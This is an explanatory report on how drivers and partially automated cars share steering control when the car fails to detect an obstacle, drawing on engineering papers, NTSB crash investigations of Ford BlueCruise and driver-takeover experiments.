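# How drivers and automated cars share control when the car has not detected an obstacle

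## What happens when the driver sees an obstacle and the car does not

Many cars can steer along a lane and hold their speed while the driver watches. Software plans a path using data from sensors, usually cameras and radar, and a motor in the steering system turns the wheel to follow it. The software can plan around only the objects it has detected. When it misses an obstacle, the path runs straight through it, and the car follows that path without slowing or warning the driver. A driver who sees the obstacle must then steer or brake against a system that is still following its planned path. How the driver and the car should share control in those few seconds is a problem for control engineering and for human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

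### Five seconds at 90 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway with lane centring on, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A crate that has fallen from a lorry comes into view 125 m ahead, 5 seconds away. The car must move 3 m sideways to clear it, which takes 3 seconds in a brisk but controlled manoeuvre. The driver therefore has 2 seconds, or 50 m of road, to see the crate, realise that the car will not react to it, and begin to steer.

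A driver who is steering by hand skips the middle step, since nothing else is going to act. With lane centring on, the step can use up the whole margin. A car that had registered the crate could also leave its swerve until 3 seconds before impact, and until then it would hold the lane exactly like a car that had registered nothing. Drivers who wait to find out which of the two they are sitting in get the answer at the moment when they should already be steering. (A system that had registered the crate might well brake sooner, so the lack of braking is a clue, though an easy one to miss.)

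Starting late requires a harder swerve or harder braking. If the crate is stationary, and *T* is the time the car would take to reach it at its current speed *v*, then moving a distance *d* sideways in that time takes an acceleration of 4*d*/*T*². This treats the swerve as a constant push to one side for half the time and an equal push back for the other half, so that the car ends up parallel to its lane again. Stopping short of the crate takes a deceleration of *v*/(2*T*).

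| Time left when the driver acts | Distance left | Sideways acceleration to move 3 m | Deceleration to stop in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 75 m | 1.3 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 50 m | 3.0 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 5.3 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 25 m | 12 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |

Tyres can provide roughly 8 to 10 m/s² of acceleration for braking or steering on dry asphalt, and less on wet. A real car also takes a moment to build up either force, so the acceleration actually needed is somewhat higher. With 3 seconds left, either braking or steering works, and braking is simpler if nobody is close behind. With 1.5 seconds left, braking takes nearly all the available grip, while steering leaves some to spare. With 1 second left, neither works. Steering can therefore still work slightly later than braking, but the driver then has to work against the system's motor on the same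 wheel.

### Who is supposed to be watching

The usual vocabulary for automated cars comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint document of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association SAE International, which SAE also publishes as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to how the driver and the system divide the driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it.

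At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, the common example, holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. At Level 2, called partial automation, the system does both at once, but the driver must watch the road and is responsible throughout. Adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring is a Level 2 system, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of using the two together in motorway traffic jams.

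ISO/SAE describe Level 2 systems as having only "limited" detection of objects and events, so a Level 2 car that fails to detect a crate may still be doing everything expected at its level. The driver is responsible for the rest of the detection, and according to the ISO/SAE document, a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver. The levels define which tasks belong to the driver and which to the car, but not how well either performs them.

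At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as dense motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. ISO/SAE call this signal a "request to intervene"; this report, like much of the research literature, calls it a takeover request. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. In a takeover, the driver resumes control from the automation, whether or not a request came first. This report uses "handover" for the opposite, when the driver gives control back to the automation, but papers differ on the term. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021), for example, uses it for control passing from the automation to the driver.

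A car cannot request a takeover for an obstacle it has not detected. It can issue a request when it detects that it has reached a limit, for instance because the lane markings have disappeared. In the case of the crate, it has detected nothing unusual. No component has broken, the display looks normal, and the steering motor keeps following a path that the software treats as clear. This is a silent failure, a failure of the automation that comes with no warning to the driver. The consequences could be worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a Level 3 driver may properly be reading, relying on several seconds' notice that never comes. A Level 2 driver is at least supposed to be watching the road. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to Level 2 safety is that the human supervisor can intervene effectively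 when necessary, which he calls "easier said than done".

### Four cases

Either party can see or miss an obstacle, which gives four combinations.

| | The automation has registered the obstacle | The automation has not registered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The driver has seen it** | Either can avoid it, but they may choose different sides | The driver must avoid it while the automation holds the lane |
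| **The driver has not seen it** | The automation must warn, brake or steer, perhaps against the driver's hands | Nobody acts |

*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes a case in which only the driver has seen an obstacle. The driver wants to avoid it, while the automation keeps to its original reference path.

Even when the driver and the car have both detected the obstacle, they can disagree about which way to steer around it. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) identifies such disagreements by comparing the signs of the steering angles intended by the human (θ_H) and the automation (θ_A). Both intend to turn the same way if the signs match, but if the signs are opposite, one intends to go left and the other right, and a compromise between them would steer the car into the obstacle.

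When only the automation has detected the obstacle, the system should act firmly rather than give way, even if a distracted driver's hands resist. A system that always gave way to the driver would work well when only the driver has seen the obstacle, but badly here. The system cannot directly tell which case it is in. If its sensor data show an empty lane and the driver starts to turn the wheel, the driver may be avoiding something, changing lanes without indicating, or falling asleep. All three begin with the car leaving the middle of an apparently clear lane, so the system needs clues other than the sensor data to distinguish them, such as how firmly the driver holds the wheel.

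When neither has seen the obstacle, nobody acts, and no arrangement of the steering makes any difference.

### Taking turns or steering together

Engineers working on remotely operated machines had terms for two parties at one set of controls long before cars could keep a lane. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s on systems for space station operations. Car researchers still quote a distinction from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which the engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote with William Verplank while they were working on underwater robots. They distinguished sharing control, when human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, when they take turns.

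When a driver has lane centring on and hands in the lap, the system steers and the driver supervises, ready to take over. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, class such supervision as a special form of traded control. Control becomes shared when the driver turns the wheel while the motor is still turning it. If the driver and the system can each sense the other's action through the wheel, this is called haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to the sense of touch).

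Sharing and trading control can be combined. Flemisch and colleagues describe a scheme called H-Mode, which has two modes in which the driver and car always share the steering but trade proportions. In one, the driver has about 80% of the authority and the system 20%, and in the other these are reversed. Authority here means how far one party's input decides what the car does when the two disagree.

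Designers disagree about whether the driver should switch the automation off to steer round the crate or steer while it stays on. The official role descriptions do not settle this. In the table of SAE levels reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 2 system "disengages immediately upon driver request". Pressing the off button is clearly a request, but the designer must decide whether a sharp turn of the wheel also counts as one, and how sharp it has to be.

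The research car from the French project ABV let the driver share the steering with a gentle correction or take over with a violent one. The project began in 2009 and developed automation for speeds below 50 km/h. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicle* (Sentouh, Popieul and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. The driver could intervene on the wheel at any time, and the driver and the system then steered together. But the automatic mode switched off if the driver's torque on the wheel exceeded a limit, which varied with the situation, or if the wheel turned faster than a fixed threshold. It also switched off if the driver braked beyond a threshold or pushed the accelerator past a hard point in the pedal's travel.

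Switching the automation off when the driver steers against it makes it clear who is in control, because the driver then steers alone and no motor pushes back. The difficulty is deciding how much force on the wheel should trigger the switch-off. If the limit is high, the driver has to overpower the motor, and its resistance then disappears while the driver is still pushing hard, so the wheel may turn further than intended. If the limit is low, the automation switches off whenever the driver shifts position. After the switch-off, nothing keeps the car in its lane, which is fine if the driver has noticed. Sentouh and colleagues insist that the driver must know at any moment "who is in charge of what".

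Leaving the automation on avoids the gap afterwards but causes a problem during the swerve, because the planned path still runs through the crate. As the driver steers left, the motor steers right, and it keeps doing so while the car is alongside the crate, when moving back to the middle of the lane could cause a collision. Sentouh and colleagues define this conflict as the driver and the assistance applying opposite torques to the wheel at the same time. They note that it also occurs when a driver merely cuts a bend. To make this approach work, the system has to weaken or redirect its torque when the driver disagrees, while still providing enough to help in ordinary driving.

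The general argument for sharing control is that it saves time. Flemisch and colleagues argue that when a supervising driver takes over, most of the delay comes from regaining a picture of the surroundings, not from moving the hands and feet. A driver whose hands are already on a moving wheel has less to catch up on. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) write in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that traded control may be the better choice if the person has enough time to get back into the task and the system can identify every situation that needs a person and announce it in time. The crate example meets neither condition, because the driver has only 2 seconds and the car gives no warning. Abbink and colleagues expect shared control to improve safety most where conditions can change quickly beyond what the designers envisaged. In any conflict, they want the machine to leave the human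 both the time and the ability to influence what it does.

They present this as a hypothesis. They conceded that they lacked solid evidence that shared control solves the known problems of traded control, because researchers, including themselves, had usually compared shared control with manual control rather than with traded control.

Soualmi, Sentouh and colleagues favored sharing control in *Automation-driver cooperative driving in presence of undetected obstacles* (2014). They wanted to let the driver briefly take control from their automated steering controller, the "E-copilot", to avoid an obstacle it had not detected, without having to switch it off or fight it.

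## Why obstacles are missed and what the car does next

Soualmi and colleagues start from an obstacle that the car has already missed. Cars miss obstacles for several reasons, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in unusual detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026). The report covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped cars at motorway speed with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, switched on. It explains how the car's sensors and software treat an object ahead, including one rule that the owner's manual leaves out.

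### From the sensors to the planned path

The Mach-E has a camera behind the windscreen, a mid-range radar behind the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners. Software searches the data for objects, combines the radar and camera results (a step called fusion) and gives each combined detection a confidence level. It then identifies the vehicle ahead in the lane, if there is one, and adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to it. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, uses the same data and brakes when the driver has not reacted to a hazard. BlueCruise brakes for a detected obstacle but does not steer around it, and lane centring keeps following the lane markings.

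Bends, crests and other vehicles can hide an obstacle from all of a car's sensors. At one of the two crash sites, on a bend with a slight crest, the NTSB calculated a clear view of at least 524 feet (160 m). A car travelling at 71 mph (114 km/h) covers that distance in about 5 seconds.

A vehicle in front can cut the time much further by hiding the obstacle. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with their front bumpers 45 m apart, and a crate lies in their lane. The leading driver sees it late and swerves 37.5 m before it. The crate then comes into the second driver's view 82.5 m ahead, which is 3.3 seconds away. The brisk swerve in the earlier example takes 3 seconds, so the second driver has 0.3 seconds to notice the crate and start steering. Engineers call this scenario a cut-out. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, includes cut-outs in its driver-assistance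 tests, revealing the hidden vehicle 2 or 3 seconds before impact.

Radar has particular difficulty with stationary objects. It measures an object's distance and how fast the gap is closing. After subtracting the car's own speed, the software gets a speed of zero for a stopped lorry, but also for road signs, bridges, crash barriers and drain covers. Many car radars judge height poorly, so a sign above the lane and a lorry stopped in it can produce similar echoes at 100 m. If the car braked for every stationary echo, it would often brake unnecessarily, for example at bridges.

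Ford chose to ignore such echoes at high speed. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors have detected it. The manual does not mention this. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. Cruise control can still stop behind a car that brakes to a halt in a queue while the radar is tracking it, but it does not respond to a car that broke down ten minutes earlier, just as if the sensors had missed it.

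A camera could tell a lorry from a bridge if its software recognises what is in the picture. The software learns from labelled examples, mostly of common things such as cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and few of these resemble a crate or a lorry lying on its side. The Mach-E logs "no vehicle" when its software has found no vehicle or other designated object within 150 m, so the crate could be in full view of the camera without appearing in the log. The manual also warns of limited detection of vehicles without tail lights at night.

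Emergency braking may not act on an object even after the software has detected it. The Mach-E grades its combined detections from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

### Braking for nothing

Designers set that bar high because a car meets far more harmless objects than dangerous ones. In an invented example, suppose a car passes 100,000 harmless stationary objects in 100,000 km and meets 10 real obstacles in its lane. The software gives each object a score, and the car brakes for anything that scores above a threshold. Harmless objects score 0 on average and real obstacles score 3, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

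| Score needed to brake | Needless brakings | Real obstacles missed, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,275 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 135 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.4 |

With the threshold at 3, the software misjudges only about one harmless object in 740, yet 96% of its brakings are needless. Raising the threshold to 4 nearly eliminates needless brakings but makes the car miss most of the real obstacles. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, while better sensing reduces both. If real obstacles scored 5 on average, a threshold of 4 would still give 3 needless brakings, but the car would miss only 1.6 obstacles out of 10.

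Waiting also helps, because an object is easier to identify at 30 m than at 100 m, but every moment of delay means harder braking. High speed makes this worse. To decide 3 seconds ahead, the car must identify the object at 60 m when travelling at 72 km/h, but at 100 m when travelling at 120 km/h. Ford's representatives gave the NTSB the same reason for the cruise control's 65 mph rule. They said that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at longer range, and that sudden braking without cause affects the traffic around the car.

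Needless braking is also a hazard. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated it as "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking". NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 44 reports for one such investigation, and its 2025 document of the same title lists 106 for another. A manufacturer that lowers its threshold after a crash into a stopped car may therefore be investigated for needless braking. BlueCruise has drawn criticism for both missed obstacles and false detections. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*, NHTSA's inquiry into the two fatal crashes found a potential for false detection of stationary objects at longer distances.

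### Holding course

A car that has missed an obstacle normally holds its lane and speed, but it may speed up after a cut-out, when the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes the obstacle. Suppose the driver has set 30 m/s and the car has been following a slower one at 25 m/s. Once the slower car leaves, cruise control treats the lane as clear and accelerates towards the obstacle to reach the set speed.

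The driver gets no warning, because the warning depends on the same detection as the braking. The Mach-E's forward collision warning has a lower threshold than its emergency braking, and radar alone can trigger it, but only for moving objects. If the radar has filtered out a stopped vehicle and the camera software has not recognised it, the car neither warns the driver nor brakes.

BlueCruise does alert drivers to limits that its software can check. It needs visible markings on both sides of the lane, and it allows hands-free driving only at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped. If a driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. In the recorded part of one of the crash trips, the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode twice. Each time, it displayed an alert and detected the driver's hands on the wheel within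 2 seconds. The software can measure lane markings and speed continuously, but it cannot measure an object it has not detected.

Fog or glare can hide an obstacle from a camera, but software may be able to recognise that the picture has deteriorated and warn the driver before any obstacle appears. In October 2024 the US safety regulator NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that the driver must supervise, copes with reduced visibility. In March 2026 it moved to a deeper engineering analysis, which will cover how well the software detects degraded visibility and what alerts it gives the driver (NHTSA, 2026).

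### Two Fords and three stopped cars

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. The Ford did not brake or swerve, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control had come up behind the same Honda and changed lanes in time. She estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that this was not a cut-out, in which a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle.

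The module that should have stored camera images and detections recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, possibly because it lost power, so it is impossible to tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software discarded it. Data from another module showed that emergency braking was enabled but the car never requested it.

The second crash is much better documented. It happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024 on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E behind it then struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. The Mach-E's module had stored data from the last 2 seconds before impact.

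| Time before impact | Ford's speed | Approximate distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, according to the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | 64 m | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.2 s | 70.7 mph | 38 m | None |
| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | 13 m | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead |
| 0 s | 72.3 mph | 0 m | Stationary vehicle |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, already in the next lane and just beyond the Elantra. The log records no vehicle ahead for over a second after it left. However, a still image that the car's own camera saved 1 second before impact shows a car in the lane about 30 m away and what looks like a person beside it. The confidence level stayed at 0 throughout. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the NTSB could not establish whether it reached the driver. The module stores only the vehicle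 that the software has selected as the one ahead, so it is impossible to tell from the log whether the software had some other trace of the Elantra. The NTSB also could not tell from 2 seconds of data whether the Genesis had hidden the Elantra until it was too late.

The NTSB calls the Ford's speed steady, but the log shows it rising from 70.7 to 72.3 mph in the final 1.2 seconds. The driver was not pressing the accelerator. Cruise control would produce such a rise when returning to its set speed after a slower car had left the lane, although the report does not give that explanation. The log's check for a blocked camera had normal values.

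In both crashes, the recorders showed that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision. The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both, attributing it to distraction and overreliance on the system, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. In San Antonio, it listed the inability of the car's automation to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it instead cited speeding and Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting function properly to BlueCruise. At the 45 mph limit, the clear view would have lasted nearly 8 seconds, and the cruise control's rule against responding to stationary vehicles would not have applied.

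Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of emergency braking to reach the confidence it needs in conditions like these, with high speed, darkness and a stationary target. KVIA reported that Ford's spokesperson later said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". By Ford's account, then, a Mach-E in working order can run into a stopped car at full speed without warning its driver.

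The NTSB made six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- It should require them to record what the automation was doing.
- It should require driver monitoring that can limit inattention and misuse.
- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines that deal with known limitations of such systems, including maximum speeds that suit their capabilities.
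- Ford should improve its driver monitoring.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, which it did not require, and restrict how far drivers can set the speed above the limit.

None of the six recommendations addresses what the steering should do when a driver swerves, since neither driver tried to swerve. NHTSA can decline such recommendations. It also has three pending inquiries of its own into BlueCruise, according to the reporter David Shepardson.

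### Comma.ai

Drivers can also add a Level 2 system to a car they already own. Comma.ai, a US company, sells a device that runs openpilot, open-source software that operates the car's adaptive cruise control and lane centring. On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering about 30,000 of these devices. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA had learned of five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of them killed three people, and four of the five injured 11 others, some seriously. NHTSA had confirmed that the system was on in several of the crashes. It initially thought that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

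Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that in one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights flashing. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The car's Comma.ai device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, which makes it harder to tell whose detection failed. NHTSA believes that modified software may have contributed to other crashes too. Before the investigation began, Comma.ai had warned on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control.

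The problem also affects cars that don't rely on a supervising driver. NHTSA is investigating Avride's self-driving cars after crashes in Texas, where videos show some of the cars failing to slow down for slow-moving or stopped vehicles.

### What the crash reports leave out

Crash investigations begin with a crash, so they provide little evidence of how often cars miss obstacles. If a driver swerves round a stopped car that the automation has missed, there is usually nothing to report. NHTSA's reporting order, in force since 2021, covers crashes with serious enough consequences, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a tow, if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The reports do not include the distance driven with the systems on, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from them either.

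A manufacturer can miss even crashes that qualify for reporting. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB considers the national data probably incomplete.

For its *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA drove each test car an average of 342 miles, mostly in heavy traffic, with the assistance systems on. Notable events occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and drivers had to intervene in 85% of them, or about once every 4 miles. The most common event was a poor response to a vehicle cutting in ahead, which is a different failure from missing a stopped car at motorway speed, so the rate does not apply to the NTSB's cases. AAA's drivers were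 also looking for faults, so they were presumably watching more closely than an ordinary owner would.

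## Whether drivers notice in time without a warning

In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was in view for about 12 seconds and the Ford's driver did nothing. The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation. A distracted driver has not seen the car ahead, while an overreliant driver may have seen it and be waiting for the Ford to brake.

To avoid an obstacle that the car has missed, the driver must look at the road, see the obstacle, conclude that the car will not avoid it, and then steer or brake. Only the third step is specific to automated driving, and test-track experiments suggest that many attentive drivers fail at it.

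Automation changes where drivers look even when they keep their eyes on the road. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers whose car steers itself look farther ahead and follow each point on the road for a shorter time, possibly because people who are not steering find it harder to predict the car's path and look farther ahead to compensate. Looking farther ahead might help them spot a distant obstacle, but an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues, cited in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), gives reason for doubt. In that experiment, drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those whose car had been steering for them also looked farther ahead, but they drove less steadily once they took over and came closer to a collision.

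### Steering that drifts without warning

Drivers are fairly good at catching a car that starts to leave its lane if they expect it. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds in a driving simulator. The simulated car steered itself at 8 m/s (about 18 mph) along a 3 m wide road and into a bend, while the drivers rested their hands loosely on the wheel. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the software added a small constant error to the car's turning rate, so that the car began to drift towards one edge of the road. It phased in the error over half a second to avoid a noticeable jerk. The drivers had to keep the car on the road, taking over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

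The researchers graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. In the most severe case, the car stopped turning and went straight, which left 2.23 seconds before it would leave the road. The drivers experienced this and three milder failures repeatedly, mixed with 24 others so that they could not learn the pattern. In half the trials they also had a memory task. They listened to a stream of spoken letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and at the end reported how many of each they had heard.

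Whenever the drivers took over, they did so before the car reached the edge. The car left the road afterwards on only 9 occasions, or 0.25% of trials. Their speed depended on the urgency. If *F* is the time that the failure allows, the time still left when the average driver took over was roughly 0.33 + 0.36*F* seconds. Applied to the four repeated failures, the formula gives these averages:

| Time until the car leaves the road | Time the driver took to respond | Time left at takeover |
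| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For each extra second drivers had to respond to a failure, they took 0.64 seconds longer to respond and added only 0.36 seconds to their safety margin. Mole and colleagues think drivers may add up the error they see over time, so that a small error takes longer to prompt a response than a large one.

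The memory task reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds. A later takeover calls for more steering, but the task made drivers' first steering correction about 12% smaller than in an equally urgent takeover without it (plausible range 3% to 20%).

Each driver's takeover timing also varied from trial to trial. In the researchers' statistical model, this variation accounted for about 61% of the spread in takeover timing, and differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. Barring the slowest drivers from using such systems would therefore leave most of the spread.

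The researchers then used the model to simulate many drivers and estimate how often a car would leave its lane. They counted a failure as a lane exit if the driver took over with less than 0.5 seconds left. To relate this to real roads, they considered a car that stops turning halfway round a bend. If the bend has radius *R*, the lane has width *w* and the car travels at speed *v*, its centre crosses the edge of the lane after about √(*wR*)/*v* seconds. This time is 1.6 seconds on a rural bend of 500 m radius at 60 mph, and 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend of 2,000 m radius at 70 mph.

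When a failure leaves drivers 2 seconds to respond, the model predicts that 1.3% will leave the lane, or 4.4% if they are also doing the memory task. Mole and colleagues regard these figures as a best case because their drivers knew that failures were coming, had plenty of practice and had no traffic to deal with, although the simulator's lack of motion and engine noise may have slowed them a little. An earlier review estimated that drivers respond about 1 second more slowly to an unexpected takeover request if they have not experienced one before. With 1 second of extra delay, the model predicts lane exits in more than 75% of failures on both example bends. The increase is so large because the average driver took over with only about a second left on such bends.

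Drivers did much worse in the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), in which partial automation reached its limit in a bend. None of the 32 drivers kept the car in its lane, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. The study concludes that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they must recognise the danger themselves by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommends that the car warn the driver before the bend. A car could use a map to give that warning, but a map would not show a crate that had just fallen from a lorry.

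### Why a crate is harder to judge than a drift

In the Leeds experiment, the driver could see the failure directly because the car was drifting further out of position on the road. A car that has failed to detect a crate stays in its lane, so the only visible sign of trouble is the crate itself.

The crate also gives little sense of urgency at first. Drivers judge how fast they are approaching an object partly from how fast it grows in their view, which researchers call looming. An object of width *w* at distance *D*, approached at speed *v*, widens in the driver's view by about *wv*/*D*² radians per second. For a crate 1 m wide, approached at 25 m/s, that is 0.09 degrees per second at 125 m, 0.25 at 75 m and 0.57 at 50 m. It reaches 2.3 at 25 m, where neither steering nor braking can prevent a collision. The crate grows most slowly in the first 2 seconds, when the driver still has time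 to decide what to do.

The Leeds percentages therefore do not apply to missed obstacles, and neither do the response times, which were measured from the start of a visible error. The other findings probably still apply: drivers act more slowly when they have more time, one person's responses vary a lot, and a mental task delays them.

### Watching the road and still crashing

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself and then met an obstacle that the car did not avoid. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the video of 76 of those drivers and recorded when each reacted.

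The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, following another XC90 at up to 70 km/h. The car's automation was simulated by the "Wizard of Oz" method, with a person in the back seat secretly doing part of the machine's work. After 30 minutes without trouble, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. The obstacle first became visible about 11 seconds before the cars reached it, as they came over a crest, but the lead car then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

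The drivers knew that they might have to intervene. Sixteen received written instructions, and the other 60 received classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise the car continuously, gave examples of situations it could not handle, including objects in the lane, and explained that they could steer or brake at any time. During the drive, drivers who looked away for too long were reminded to watch the road. The researchers also required 30 of the 76 to keep their hands on the wheel, and reminded them if they let go for more than 5 seconds.

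Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle:

| Crashes | No hands-on rule | Hands-on rule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy car | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 30 |
| Rubbish bag | 9 of 31 | 4 of 15 | 13 of 46 |
| Total | 12 of 46 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 76 |

Drivers hit the dummy car just as often as the rubbish bag, even though some may have thought a bag was not worth avoiding. Classroom training did not prevent the crashes either. In the three groups where every driver had that training, 12 of 45 crashed.

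Looking away doesn't explain the crashes either. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. The researchers used video to note when each driver first looked surprised, for example by sitting up to see better. Half had done so by about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, well before the lead car moved out of the way. Half of them started steering only in the last 1.5 seconds, about a second after the obstacle had come fully into view. Among those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

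Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although they had been told otherwise, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to do something. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did.

High-trust drivers typically started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. By the swerve formula used earlier, moving 3 m sideways in 1.1 seconds requires a sideways acceleration of about 10 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit of the tyres. Doing it in 1.9 seconds requires 3.3 m/s², which is a firm swerve but within that limit.

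The drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit something may well remember having trusted the car more. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report that trust was associated with crashing, without claiming that it caused the crashes. The order of events on the video is firmer evidence because it does not depend on memory. Most drivers saw the obstacle, and some watched it until they hit it.

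### Waiting for the car to brake

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what the drivers expected to see. On their account, the brain constantly predicts what the eyes will see, and people act when the prediction is wrong by enough. Drivers who expect the car to brake also expect the obstacle to grow in their view beforehand. They are not surprised until it grows more than it would before an automatic stop, and by then little time remains.

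An experiment on adaptive cruise control by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues is consistent with the idea that drivers brake late because they wait for the car to respond. When the car ahead braked and the system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control. Those drivers had no reason to wait, because ordinary cruise control holds a set speed and never slows for traffic.

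Expectations alone do not explain the crashes, since more than half of the high-trust drivers in the Volvo avoided the obstacle, although they presumably had much the same expectations as those who hit it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that some drivers had been following the movement of the car ahead more closely, while others were watching the scene only in a general way. The drivers who crashed had looked at the road less during the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. They also tended to show surprise later than the high-trust drivers who avoided it, but this difference was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

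Waiting is the right response when the car has detected the hazard. In the study *Do you trust me?*, people rode for a couple of hours on public roads in a car that was secretly steered by an experimenter in the back seat. The car then swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly appeared, and most of the participants did not intervene. *Do you trust me?* interprets this as a sign of trust, although participants were not asked how much they trusted the car. If the car had missed the hazard, the same inaction would have led to a crash. Drivers learn to wait a little longer each time the car swerves or stops successfully, which happens many times in a car that almost never fails.

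Pipkorn and colleagues point out that improving lane centring may make drivers worse at stepping in when the system still fails. Drivers are likely to steer more often, and to trust the system less, if it keeps to its lane less precisely.

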